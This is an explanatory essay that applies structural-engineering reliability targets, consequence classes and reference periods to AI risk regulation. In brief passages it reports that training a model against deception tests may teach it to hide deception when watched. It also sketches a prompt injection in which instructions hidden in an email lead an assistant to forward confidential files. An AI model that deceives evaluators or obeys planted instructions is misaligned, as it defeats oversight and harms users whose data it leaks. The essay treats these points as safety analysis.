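# Setting acceptable failure probabilities for deployed AI systems: what structural codes can and cannot teach

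## What a target failure probability is

A target failure probability is the highest chance of failure that a building code accepts for a class of structures over a stated period, usually 1 year or 50. For an ordinary office building, one widely used international table sets it at about 1 in 100,000 a year. Few engineers ever calculate such a probability, because committees have already chosen the loads and safety margins in the code so that a design that follows the rules ends up close to the target. AI governance researchers have recently asked whether regulators or companies could set similar targets for AI systems.

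Vrouwenvelder (2023), in *Target reliability in (building) codes of practice*, dates research on explicit targets to the years after 1970 and finds no formal targets in codes before then. Engineers relied instead on a factor of safety. Bruce Ellingwood, who led the American work at what is now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the old method in NIST's *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*. A designer might keep the stress in the steel below 60% of its yield stress, a factor of safety of 5/3. That factor was a value judgment based on experience, and nobody knew what probability of collapse it implied. Ellingwood thinks the method worked well as long as construction changed slowly and committees had time to learn from failures. By the 1970s, a run of earthquakes and hurricanes had exposed gaps in the codes, and engineers wanted margins they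 could defend with numbers.

### One beam

A steel beam that carries an office floor has a resistance R, which is the largest bending moment it can take. A bending moment is the turning effect that a weight exerts on a beam. The load S is the bending moment that the floor, the furniture and the people produce. Nobody knows R or S exactly, because steel leaves the mill somewhat stronger or weaker than specified, and no one can predict how much furniture the tenants will put on the floor, or where, over the next fifty years.

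The beam holds as long as R is larger than S. The boundary between holding and failing, R − S = 0, is the limit state. The international standard ISO 2394, *General principles on reliability for structures* (2015), defines a limit state more generally as the "state beyond which a structure no longer satisfies the design criteria". An ultimate limit state concerns the maximum load the structure can bear, while a serviceability limit state concerns normal use, for instance a floor that sags until the doors stick.

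Since R and S are both uncertain, the margin between them is uncertain too. The failure probability is the chance that the margin comes out negative:

Pf = P(R − S < 0)

As an invented example, suppose R averages 250 units with a standard deviation of 20, and S averages 150 with a standard deviation of 15. Suppose also that they vary independently and that each follows the bell-shaped normal distribution. The margin then averages 100, with a standard deviation of √(20² + 15²) = 25. The beam fails only if the margin falls at least 100, or four standard deviations, below its average. The probability of that is about 3 in 100,000.

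The four is the reliability index, β. When R and S are normal and independent,

β = (μR − μS) / √(σR² + σS²)

where μ stands for an average and σ for a standard deviation. The general definition in ISO 2394 starts from the probability instead: β = −Φ⁻¹(Pf), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. So β holds no information that the failure probability lacks. It is the same quantity on another scale, with higher values for safer structures, and engineers like it because 4.2 is easier to handle than 0.000013.

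| Reliability index β | Failure probability | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | about 10⁻³ | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3.7 | about 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 10,000 |
| 4.2 | about 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 100,000 |
| 4.7 | about 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 1,000,000 |

If the standard deviation of the load doubles from 15 to 30 and the averages stay the same, the factor of safety, average strength divided by average load, is still 250/150, or 5/3. But the standard deviation of the margin rises to 36, β drops to 2.8, and the failure probability rises to nearly 3 in 1,000, almost ninety times what it was. Structures with the same factor of safety can therefore have very different chances of collapse.

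Theodore Galambos, one of the engineers behind the American change of method, found the same thing in steel. Galambos, in *Load and Resistance Factor Design*, a paper of 1981, took a beam that runs continuously over two spans of 28 feet and designed it under three sets of rules. He used a version of the formula that works with the ratio of strength to load:

β = ln(R̄/S̄) / √(VR² + VS²)

Here the bars mark averages, and each V is a standard deviation divided by its average. One part of the 1978 American steel specification led to a beam weighing 62 pounds per foot. He put its average strength at 6,065 kip-inches (a unit of bending moment) and the average load at 2,333, with V at 0.13 for strength and 0.11 for load. These values give a β of 5.6. Another part of the specification and the new probability-based rules both led to a lighter beam, 50 pounds per foot, with a β of 3.5.

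The same rulebook allowed both values, which, taken literally, mean failure probabilities of about 1 in 100 million and 2 in 10,000 over the fifty years that the load figures cover. Galambos did not take them literally, because engineers do not know the distributions of strength and load very precisely. He used β mainly to compare designs. His rule of thumb was that raising β by one cuts the failure probability by very roughly a factor of ten. The factor is larger in the range that codes use today, where going from 3.7 to 4.7 cuts the probability nearly a hundredfold.

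### The nine-cell table

The best-known guidance on how large β should be comes from the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), an international body whose model code provides much of the basis for ISO 2394. *Target Reliability*, a chapter of that code, sorts structures by how bad a failure would be and by the relative cost of safety, meaning what it costs to lower the failure probability a little further. Each has three grades, and each of the nine combinations has a target β for ultimate limit states over a period of one year.

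| Relative cost of safety | Minor consequences | Moderate consequences | Large consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | β = 3.1 (10⁻³) | β = 3.3 (5 × 10⁻⁴) | β = 3.7 (10⁻⁴) |
| Normal | β = 3.7 (10⁻⁴) | β = 4.2 (10⁻⁵) | β = 4.4 (5 × 10⁻⁶) |
| Small | β = 4.2 (10⁻⁵) | β = 4.4 (5 × 10⁻⁶) | β = 4.7 (10⁻⁶) |

JCSS marks the middle cell as the most common design situation. It covers an office or apartment building where extra safety costs a normal amount, and the calculated chance of collapse should be no more than about 1 in 100,000 in any year. The top right cell covers a hospital or a main bridge where extra safety is expensive, and a chance of about 1 in 10,000 a year is acceptable.

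The hospital's target allows ten times the failure probability of the office's, even though losing the hospital would be worse. JCSS derived the targets by weighing the cost of more safety against the losses it would prevent, so the allowed failure probability is higher where further safety is very expensive. Existing buildings often belong in the top row because strengthening a finished structure usually costs far more than adding steel to a design.

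JCSS calls the values tentative. They apply to structures as designed and exclude human error. For lasting damage that impairs normal use but endangers no one, the target probabilities are far higher, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 a year.

A Nordic table of 1978, which Vrouwenvelder reproduces, uses the type of failure as its second axis instead of cost. It distinguishes structures that would bend and give warning from those that would snap without any. For a sudden, brittle failure with very serious consequences, the Nordic committee wanted a β of 5.2. The cost axis has prevailed internationally, and Köhler's *Target Reliability II*, slides for a JCSS course, gives the nine cells as the current values in both the JCSS code and ISO 2394. Köhler adds that it is difficult to place a real structure in the right cell. One reason is that the tables don't clearly define "large", "normal" and "small"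 cost, so two competent engineers could choose neighbouring rows and end up with targets a factor of ten apart.

### Three levels of decision

Engineers can use such a target directly, work without one, or follow simpler rules that have one built in. ISO 2394 distinguishes three levels of approach along these lines, and Köhler (2020), in *Reliability requirements for structural engineering decision making*, explains when each is normally used.

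At the risk-informed level, the engineer has no target failure probability to meet. The engineer sets out the possible designs, estimates what each would cost, how likely it is to fail and what would be lost if it did, including lives, and looks for the design with the best expected outcome. The chosen design's failure probability is a result of this analysis. Köhler reserves this level for exceptional cases, where both the consequences and the uncertainties are unusual. It requires a great deal of expertise, and he expects the person in charge to make the decision, using the analysis as information.

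At the reliability-based level, the engineer takes the target failure probability as given, calculates the failure probability of a proposed design and changes the dimensions until the design meets the target. The calculation does not include costs and consequences because whoever set the target has already allowed for them. This level suits cases with unusual uncertainties but ordinary consequences.

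Nearly everything else falls under the semi-probabilistic level, the default in most design codes. Here the designer uses partial factors. A partial factor is a multiplier on a load or a strength that lets designers meet a target without calculating probabilities. The designer starts from so-called characteristic values, which are pessimistic by design. For a material, this is typically the strength that only 5% of specimens fall below. For wind, it may be the load that the worst gust of the year exceeds in only 2% of years. The designer then divides the strength by one factor, multiplies each load by another, and compares the results:

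Rk / γM ≥ γG·Gk + γQ·Qk

In this check, Rk is the characteristic strength, Gk is the weight of the structure itself, Qk is a variable load such as wind, and the γ's are the partial factors. Köhler lists typical factors from the Eurocodes, the European design standards: 1.35 for self-weight, 1.5 for variable loads, and, for strength, 1.50 for reinforced concrete, 1.25 for glued laminated timber and 1.00 for structural steel. For example, a reinforced concrete beam might have a characteristic strength of 300 units, a self-weight effect of 60 and a wind effect of 70. Dividing the strength by 1.50 gives 200. Multiplying the self-weight effect by 1.35 and the wind effect by 1.5 gives 81 and 105, a total of 186. The beam passes because 186 is less than 200.

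An engineer can do that check in a minute on a pocket calculator, without using a probability distribution or β, because the factors already account for the uncertainty. In Köhler's figures, the strength of concrete varies by 17% of its average and that of steel by 7%, which is one reason concrete has the larger factor. Wind also has a larger factor than the weight of a floor because it is harder to predict.

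The code committee does the probability calculation beforehand. In outline, it takes a range of typical designs, calculates the β each would have under a trial set of factors, and adjusts the factors until the β values are as close as possible to the target. One common method minimises Σ(βi − βt)², the sum of squared differences between each design's index βi and the target βt. Köhler describes the higher levels as the means of checking and calibrating the lower ones.

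This convenience for the designer reduces accuracy, because one set of factors covers thousands of different structures and they will not all meet the target exactly. When Köhler tested the Eurocode factors on steel, concrete and timber under different mixtures of self-weight and variable load, β varied between mixtures about as much as the official targets differ between the least and most important classes of building. A building can therefore pass every check in the code and still have a different failure probability from the one the code's writers intended.

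### Where the number comes from

*Current Safety Acceptance Criteria in Codes and Standards* (2008), a review from an American structural engineering conference, lists three ways to set a target. Cost optimisation finds the design with the lowest total of building cost and expected cost of failure, and uses that design's failure probability as the target. Protection of life limits the danger to people, even if a less safe structure would be cheaper overall. Calibration to earlier codes calculates the β of structures that engineers already build and the public already tolerates, and makes that the requirement.

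Committees combine these methods. The JCSS numbers come from cost-benefit analysis of simple example structures, but JCSS notes that they also agree with calibration studies and statistics. The United States committee behind the 1980s load factors started from existing buildings instead. It found that a β of about 3.0 occurred most often for ordinary vertical loads, and adopted it. Ellingwood's list in the NIST account is more practical than the review's. Alongside historically acceptable designs, it includes professional consensus and "legislative or regulatory fiat".

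The formulas are exact, but choosing the target takes a good deal of judgment. The National Academies' *Risk-Informed Approaches to Safety Regulation* describes the low target probabilities for high-consequence events as somewhat arbitrary, and adds that no one knows exactly what failure rate society would accept for buildings. The Eurocode target for ordinary buildings is an annual β of 4.7, which allows about a tenth of the failure probability in the middle cell of the JCSS table. Köhler looked for a document explaining how the European committee chose this target and found none.

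### The question for AI

Lawmakers have also written acceptable risk into the rules for AI, mostly without a number. The European Union's AI Act requires that the risk left in a high-risk system after all safety measures "is judged to be acceptable". Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, reviewed the European, Chinese and American frameworks and found that none defines acceptable risk in measurable terms. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish risk thresholds from capability thresholds. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that will be accepted. A target failure probability is one example, with the severity given by the class of structure. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that triggers further safety measures, such as the ability to guide someone through making a biological weapon.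 It uses ability as a proxy for risk, as if a building code required stronger columns above a certain height without anyone estimating the tower's chance of collapse. Ability is easier to test than risk, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers of the most advanced models mostly use capability thresholds. A former ExxonMobil reliability engineer, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), knew of no major AI lab that had published anything like a concrete estimate of the risk remaining after its precautions.

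Some researchers propose to borrow the engineers' method. Levy and Perl want a public authority to set an acceptable failure probability, and statistical tests would then show whether a system stays below it. Their model is aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) likewise points to industrial standards that turn acceptable risk into target probabilities of dangerous failure. Koessler and colleagues support risk thresholds in principle but consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable for these thresholds to be decisive on their own. For now, they would use them to inform decisions and help set capability thresholds. Galambos, by contrast, could base one term of his formula on 41 beam tests and others on measurements of steel and floor loads. For numerical targets to work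 for AI, a deployed system must first have something comparable to R and S, namely a boundary that counts as failure and enough evidence on both sides of it to estimate how often the system will cross it.

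## Consequence classes: how bad a failure would be

A consequence class is a group of structures whose failure would do a similar amount of harm. An engineer has to assign a building to a class before looking up its permitted failure probability in a table, and moving the building to the next class can change that probability tenfold.

The three columns of the JCSS table (minor, moderate and large) are consequence classes, and JCSS separates them by a ratio called ρ (rho). Holický (2017), in *Reliability Required for Heritage Structures*, writes it as

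ρ = (Cstr + Cf) / Cstr

where Cstr is what the structure costs to build and Cf is what its failure would cost. To take invented figures, an office block that costs €20 million to build and would cause €50 million of losses by collapsing has a ρ of 3.5. Subtracting 1 gives the failure cost as a multiple of the construction cost.

| Class | ρ | Failure cost | JCSS examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | below about 2 | less than the construction cost | farm buildings, silos, masts |
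| Moderate | 2 to 5 | one to four times the construction cost | offices, factories, apartment buildings |
| Large | 5 to 10 | four to nine times the construction cost | main bridges, theatres, hospitals, high-rises |

Because the ratio compares harm with what the owner spent, a cheap structure can rank above an expensive one. A temporary grandstand costs little and holds hundreds of people, so its ρ is far higher than that of a warehouse that costs the same.

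When ρ is above 10, JCSS counts the consequences as extreme only if the failure cost is also large in absolute terms. A €50,000 mast that would crush €600,000 of equipment if it fell has a ρ of 13, but the loss is modest. A dam above a city meets both conditions. The table gives no target for such a structure, and JCSS instead recommends a full cost-benefit analysis, which might show that the structure should not be built.

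The ratio is less exact than it looks, because JCSS counts "direct failure costs" and Holický finds it unclear where those end. If a bridge collapses, the direct costs surely include the wreckage and the victims, but a year of detours for a whole region could cost more than either. Holický counts all costs, direct and indirect. He concedes that the artistic value of a historic building is often hard to price, and leaves it to expert judgement.

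### The European classes

EN 1990, the Eurocode that sets the principles for all the others, classifies structures only by the consequences of failure, whereas the JCSS also classifies them by the cost of safety. *Target Reliability Levels in Present Standards* (Holický, Marková and Sýkora, 2014) lists the three reliability classes in EN 1990. The two columns of β describe the same level of safety over different reference periods.

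| Class | Examples | β for 1 year | β for 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| RC1, low consequences | agricultural buildings | 4.2 (10⁻⁵) | 3.3 (5 × 10⁻⁴) |
| RC2, medium | residences, offices | 4.7 (10⁻⁶) | 3.8 (7 × 10⁻⁵) |
| RC3, high | grandstands, public buildings | 5.2 (10⁻⁷) | 4.3 (9 × 10⁻⁶) |

For an ordinary office, EN 1990 sets a target reliability index of 4.7 and JCSS sets 4.2, a tenfold difference in failure probability. The difference grows to about fiftyfold for a public building with large consequences and a normal cost of safety, where the targets are 5.2 and 4.4. A low cost of safety doesn't explain the difference for the office, because the JCSS target is only 4.4 even in the row where extra safety costs least.

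Part of the gap may come from the conversion between annual and fifty-year values. Pairing an annual 4.7 with 3.8 over fifty years assumes that each year is an independent trial, but a beam that left the mill too weak stays weak every year. Holický and colleagues therefore suggest that 3.8 over fifty years corresponds better to an annual 4.5. That would shrink the gap, but two expert bodies with long experience of office buildings would still disagree by a factor of about four.

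In everyday design, engineers account for the consequence class by multiplying the loads by 0.9 for low consequences, 1.0 for medium and 1.1 for high. This adjustment is crude, given how unevenly the standard load factors control reliability. *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes* (Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen, 2023) reports values of β between 2.4 and 4.5 over fifty years across 810 design cases, a wider range than the official targets of 3.3 to 4.3.

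The second generation of the Eurocodes keeps classes CC1 to CC3 and adds CC0 below them and CC4 above. *EN 1990 Eurocode* (Formichi, 2025), a set of slides by the chair of the responsible European committee, shows all five classes, with a β of 3.8 over fifty years still the central reference value. Designers of CC0 structures may use other rules instead of the Eurocodes. StruSoft, a maker of engineering software, notes that the new code doesn't fully cover CC4 either, and expects both new classes to be very rare in practice. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) has long cautioned that nuclear installations and dams may need provisions beyond the Eurocodes. So the Eurocodes, like JCSS, give no ready-made number for the worst cases.

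The first generation of Eurocodes already had three consequence classes, with a β for each. DIBt, the German building-technology institute, says the second generation ties failure probability more strongly to consequences. That seems overstated for ordinary buildings, but the earthquake rules do draw finer distinctions. According to JRC's *The second generation Eurocodes* (2025), they split the top class in two and require structures in each higher class to survive rarer, stronger shaking without coming near collapse. The return period of that shaking, the average time between shocks of that strength, is 800 years for CC1, 1,600 for CC2, and 2,500 and 5,000 for the two halves of CC3.

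Each country can still choose its own consequence classes and reliability levels. BSI's *Eurocode — Basis of structural and geotechnical design* (2026), the British edition of the current text, lists the clauses on both as open to national choice and gives March 2028 as the deadline for withdrawing conflicting national standards.

### Sudden failure and failure with warning

American engineers use four risk categories, defined in ASCE 7, the load standard of the American Society of Civil Engineers. Category I covers storage sheds and other buildings that few people enter, category II homes and most businesses, category III schools and large gathering places, and category IV hospitals and emergency services. The 2022 edition, ASCE 7-22, states an annual failure probability for each category and also distinguishes how a failure unfolds. Its targets for ordinary loads are these:

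| Risk category | Neither sudden nor spreading | Sudden or spreading | Sudden and spreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| II | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| III | 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| IV | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |

STRUCTURE magazine's *What Has Changed and Why?* pairs the first value for category II with a β of 3.0, which refers to fifty years even though the probability is annual. The permitted probability falls more than fortyfold across that row, but only sixfold down the first column, from an ordinary office to a hospital. In this table, the permitted probability therefore depends more on the manner of failure than on the purpose of the building.

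A structure that would fail without warning needs a lower failure probability, because people have less chance to escape. A ductile steel beam bends a long way before it breaks, so people see the floor sag and the plaster crack and leave, whereas a brittle beam snaps. Suppose a collapse would kill 20 people without warning but only 2 after several hours of visible sagging. At equal failure probabilities, the sudden collapse carries ten times the expected deaths, so its probability would have to be ten times lower to make the expected deaths equal. The Nordic table of 1978 lowers the failure probability by about a factor of ten at each step from ductile to brittle. For serious consequences, Vrouwenvelder gives its annual β as 3.7 for a ductile failure with strength in reserve, 4.2 for a ductile failure without reserve and 4.7 for a brittle failure.

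Damage that spreads belongs in the same table because it adds to the harm from the first failure. In 1968, a gas explosion in one flat at Ronan Point, a London tower block, brought down an entire corner of the building. Under the new Eurocode, structures should be robust, meaning that unforeseen events shouldn't cause damage out of proportion to the original cause.

Few codes are as explicit about warning before failure as the American one. The new EN 1990 lists it as one factor in choosing a reliability level, along with public aversion to failure and the expense of reducing risk. Vrouwenvelder, in *Target reliabilities in codes of practice*, calls the role of warning in the codes unclear. A Danish guide to choosing a consequence class leaves out ductility and warning, according to the summary published by ANSI, the American standards institute.

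The American standard has inconsistencies of its own. ASCE's *Ensuring Load Safety for all Infrastructure* lists separate target tables for tsunamis and extraordinary events as new in the 2022 edition. Earthquakes have their own target too: a 1% chance of collapse in fifty years, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴ a year. That is many times the probability in the table for the failure of a single member, even though a collapse is far worse. STRUCTURE magazine's *Are Target Performance Objectives Consistent with Recent Damage Observations?* sets the two figures side by side and asks the same question about tornadoes. The 2022 edition introduced tornado loads, but only for categories III and IV. Most industrial buildings fall in category II, so the new rules would normally pass over a factory like the one in Mayfield, Kentucky, which a tornado wrecked in December 2021 with many workers inside. The class here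 decides whether designers consider a hazard at all. (It might have made little difference. For a category III building in Mayfield, the article calculates that the ordinary wind rules already demand more of the main frame than the tornado rules do.)

### Aircraft and industrial controls

Aviation regulators use a much steeper scale. The American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, sets it out for large aircraft in its advisory circular AC 25.1309-1B (2024):

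| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | 10⁻³ |
| Major | much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

The last figure comes from the accident record. Older airliners had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of those, or 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the 10⁻⁷ equally among them. They also require that no single failure, however improbable, can cause a catastrophe.

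IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels. A typical system it covers closes a valve when the pressure in a reactor climbs too high. For functions that work continuously, level 1 allows between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, and each further level cuts that range by a factor of ten, down to between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ at level 4. For a function that operates less than once a year, the standard limits the chance that it fails when needed, from at most 1 in 10 at level 1 to at most 1 in 10,000 at level 4. One common method bases the level on how severe the harm would be, how often the event would happen without protection, how often people are in the danger zone, and whether they could get away, which depends partly on whether they are warned.

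The allowed failure probability varies by a factor of a million across the aviation scale, a hundred across EN 1990, and twenty across the normal-cost row of JCSS. The difference makes sense because the aviation classes run from spilled coffee to the death of everyone on board, while between ρ = 2 and ρ = 10 the failure cost grows only from one to nine times the construction cost. Harm from AI systems varies at least as widely as harm in aviation, so an AI scale with only three steps, each allowing a tenth of the failures of the last, would probably cover too narrow a range of probabilities.

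Aviation also assigns the class to a failure condition rather than to a whole aircraft, so a reading light and the elevator controls on the same aircraft have completely different targets. When functions share software, IEC 61508 requires all of it to meet the strictest level among those functions unless the designers can show that the functions are sufficiently independent.

### What the AI laws classify

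The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by purpose. It bans some practices, such as social scoring and manipulation that causes significant harm, and places heavy duties on high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are products that EU law already requires to have an outside assessment, such as lifts and medical devices, or safety components of those products. Others are high-risk because their purpose is on a list that includes hiring, exam scoring, credit scoring, policing and the safe running of water, gas and electricity supplies. A listed system can be exempt if it does only a narrow preparatory task and poses no significant risk. Below this tier, chatbots must tell people that they are talking to a machine, and most other systems face few or no requirements.

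As consequence classes, the tiers are very broad. Software that doses chlorine into a city's water and software that marks exams can both be high-risk, although one could poison thousands of people and the other could unfairly deny a student a university place. The makers of both must bring the remaining risk down to an acceptable level, but the same failure probability could hardly suit both. ρ would not help to rank high-risk systems, because some of the harms are hard to price. Discrimination in hiring, for example, harms a fundamental right, which is at least as hard to price as the artistic value that Holický left to experts.

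The Act classifies general-purpose models separately, by size and ability rather than by use. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have extra duties, and the Act presumes such risk once training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

California started with the harm a model could cause. SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder, extortion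 or theft.

An engineer would recognise the thresholds of 50 deaths and $1 billion as the definition of a top consequence class, but "foreseeable and material" doesn't set a target probability. The definition also covers only certain causes. If a model misread a sensor, overdosed a city's water and killed 60 people, the incident would probably fall outside the definition despite the death toll, because a mistake is neither murder nor a cyberattack. Structural codes do exclude some causes from the calculated probability of failure, but a hospital's consequence class doesn't depend on what makes it collapse.

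The ratio ρ is also hard to apply to AI because it depends on whose costs are counted. If a model cost $1 billion to train, an incident that does $1 billion of damage gives a ρ of 2, on the border between minor and moderate. If ρ is instead calculated from the $100,000 a small company spent connecting that model to its customers, the same damage gives a ρ of about 10,000. JCSS can use the ratio because a building has one construction cost and usually one owner who pays it. With AI, one company pays for the training and thousands of others pay for deployments. An absolute scale of harm, like California's or aviation's, avoids this problem.

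### Hidden failures

Whether an AI failure gives warning should affect its consequence class, as it does for beams. The former reliability engineer who writes for MIRI distinguishes evident failures, such as a flat tyre, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare, which drivers discover only when they need it. An AI system that fails to start is an evident failure, while one that gives wrong doses for a rare drug is a hidden failure that can continue for months.

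He worries that AI training may turn the first kind into the second. Developers test a model for deception by giving it a tempting opportunity to deceive them. If they then train the model to pass that test, it may become honest, or it may become better at recognising tests and hiding deception. Structural engineers don't have this problem, because beams don't learn from load tests. By the American table's logic, a model that could fail in this way belongs in the column for sudden failures or, if many deployments share it, in the column for sudden and spreading failures.

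Consequence classes have another weakness when failures vary widely in severity. In *A Severity-Aware Reliability Index for Risk-Informed Structural Design*, Leblouba, Barakat and Awad (2025) simulated two structures that each failed about 1% of the time. When they failed, the load exceeded the strength by twice as much on average in one structure as in the other. Their failure probabilities and reliability indices (β) were almost identical, so neither measure could be used to tell them apart. The paper proposes five severity levels based on the average depth of failure.

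The same thing could easily happen with medical advice. Two chatbots might both give bad advice in 1% of conversations, but one mostly sends healthy people to the doctor needlessly, while the other sometimes tells someone having a heart attack to lie down. A single class for "wrong medical advice" would set the same target for both. Aviation's method is better here because it treats the needless visit and the missed heart attack as separate failure conditions, each with its own limit.

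### One model in three jobs

A general-purpose model is the hardest case for any of these schemes. The same model might draft emails in an office, advise patients through a hospital's app, and adjust the pumps and chlorine doses of a city's water supply.

Structural practice favours classifying an AI model by its use. A steel mill sells identical beams for barns and hospitals, and the consequence class is assigned to the building. Under the same approach, using a model to draft emails would face light requirements, and the stricter ones would fall on a water company using the same model, which knows its own pipes and alarms. The AI Act largely works this way. A company that repurposes a general-purpose system for a high-risk use takes on the legal duties of a provider. But converting a barn into a theatre takes months and usually requires a permit, whereas an office worker can use an email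 assistant for medical advice just by typing a question about chest pain.

The argument for classifying the model itself is that all three jobs depend on it. If a flaw makes the model misread decimal points, the emails, the medical advice and the chlorine doses may all go wrong in the same week, and only the developer can retrain it. Under the IEC rule on shared software, the whole model would then have to meet the standard for the water supply. This is safe, but it would require that reliability even when the model is only helping someone write an email. A model on its own also has no failure probability, just as a beam has a resistance R but no load S until somebody puts it in a building.

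A third approach classifies a system by the worst it could do. MIRI's engineer says that people in his old profession habitually look for the credible scenario with the worst consequences. In a refinery, an exploding reactor is credible but a meteor strike is not. For advanced AI, he takes human extinction as the worst credible outcome, which would put a model far beyond ρ = 10 regardless of its use. He argues that mature industries don't begin operations unless they can guarantee the required level of safety, and JCSS similarly allows for the conclusion that a structure should not be built. However, experts who disagree about whether such a disaster is credible will disagree about a model's class by many orders of magnitude. And if every advanced model falls in the extreme class, the classification no longer distinguishes the email assistant from the waterworks system.

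A narrower version of the third approach works better for the three jobs. It classifies a deployment by the worst outcome it can cause with the access it actually has. An email assistant that can only suggest text for a person to read and send can do little damage. If it can also open attachments and send messages by itself, a stranger could hide instructions in an email and get it to forward confidential files. The assistant should then move up a class, even though its job is still email.

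Deployers could then lower the class by limiting the model's access, much as engineers separate functions to satisfy the IEC rule. The water company could install a mechanical limiter on the chlorine dose that the model can't override. Without the limiter, the model itself would have to meet the strict target for failures that could poison a city. As long as the limiter works independently of the model, a wrong dose from the model is a nuisance, and the limiter has to provide most of the reliability that the target requires. It is a simple device that engineers know how to test.

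Some harms, however, don't depend on any deployer's precautions. The waterworks can limit its chlorine, but it can't stop the same model from helping someone elsewhere make a nerve agent. For those harms, the consequence class has to apply to the model itself, and the developer has to meet the target failure probability.

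## Reference period and unit of exposure

A requirement to keep a model's failure probability below 1 in 100,000 doesn't establish how safe the model must be unless it specifies whether the figure applies to one request, one year or the model's whole life. For a busy service, these targets differ in strictness by many orders of magnitude. Structural engineers state a reference period, the length of time to which a failure probability refers. In *Reliability based structural design*, Vrouwenvelder (2014) considers almost any statement about a structure's reliability meaningless without one.

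Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch public works agency, requires a β of 4.3 over 100 years for new road bridges, 3.3 over 30 years for older bridges in use, and 2.5 over 15 years as the bare minimum on secondary roads (de Vries, Steenbergen and Maljaars, 2023, *Annual reliability requirements for bridges and viaducts*). These numbers are not enough to compare the risks in any one year. For a concrete bridge, de Vries and colleagues calculated that the lowest annual β would be 4.9, 3.7 and 2.8 respectively. Comparing worst years, a bridge at the bare minimum is therefore about 5,000 times as likely to fail as a new one.

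The reference period, which is the time covered by the failure target and the loads, can differ from the design working life, which is how long the owner expects to use the structure without major repairs. For an office meant to stand for fifty years, an engineer can use either an annual target with one year's loads or a fifty-year target with fifty years' loads. Holický, Marková and Sýkora (2015), in *Target reliability levels in Eurocodes and ISO standards*, expect the beams to be about the same size either way, provided the two targets match.

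### From one year to fifty

To match them, start with the chance of survival. A building with an annual reliability index β₁ fails in a given year with probability Φ(−β₁), so it survives the year with probability 1 − Φ(−β₁), which equals Φ(β₁). If the years are independent, the chance of surviving n of them is that number multiplied by itself n times:

Φ(βₙ) = Φ(β₁)ⁿ

For small probabilities, this means the failure probability over n years is about n times the annual one. EN 1990 gives ordinary offices an annual β of 4.7, which is a failure probability of 1.3 in a million. Over 50 years, that adds up to 6.5 in 100,000, or a β of 3.83, and the code's 50-year value is 3.8. The match is less close for the other two classes. The formula converts annual values of 4.2 and 5.2 into 50-year values of 3.2 and 4.4, while the code gives 3.3 and 4.3.

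The worst storms of different years can reasonably be treated as independent, but the strength of the columns from year to year cannot. Holický and colleagues allow for this by replacing n with n/k, where k is the number of years that behave like a single trial. They suggest a k of 1 where wind, snow or traffic governs, and 5 to 10 for offices where the main uncertainty is the weight of furniture and other long-term floor loads. For masonry and foundations, which mostly carry constant weight, k can be as large as the number of years in the whole period.

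| k | Independent trials in 50 years | Failure probability over 50 years | β over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50 | 6.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.8 |
| 10 years | 5 | 6.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.4 |
| 50 years | 1 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.7 |

All three rows start from the same annual β of 4.7, but structures with the same β over fifty years can have different annual values. De Vries and colleagues compared two bridges with a span of 50 metres, based the traffic loads on measurements from a Dutch motorway, and chose the strengths so that each bridge had a β of exactly 3.8 over fifty years. The concrete bridge's own weight made up 70% of its load. Its annual β was lowest in the first year, at 4.3, and rose afterwards. That first year accounts for about 12% of the bridge's fifty-year failure probability, compared with 2% if the risk were spread evenly. On the steel bridge, traffic made up 70% of the load, and the lowest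 annual β was 4.6, close to the code's 4.7.

### Quay walls that have survived

The effect is stronger in quay walls, which hold back the soil behind a ship's berth. Soil varies a good deal and engineers can sample only a little of it, but the soil behind a finished wall stays much the same. *Time-dependent reliability analysis of service-proven quay walls subject to corrosion-induced degradation* (Roubos, Allaix and colleagues, 2020) examines how this affects the failure probability over 75 years.

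The researchers started from a real quay wall in Rotterdam, a row of steel tubes with sheet piles between them and anchors in the ground behind. They simulated 10 million versions of it, each with its own soil properties, steel strength and error in the calculation method, which stayed the same from year to year. The loads on the quay and the water levels changed at random each year. After each simulated year, the researchers counted the walls that had failed, for example because the stress in the steel exceeded its yield strength, and continued with only the walls that hadn't. They did this without corrosion and for nine different corrosion curves, with about 750 million calculations for each curve.

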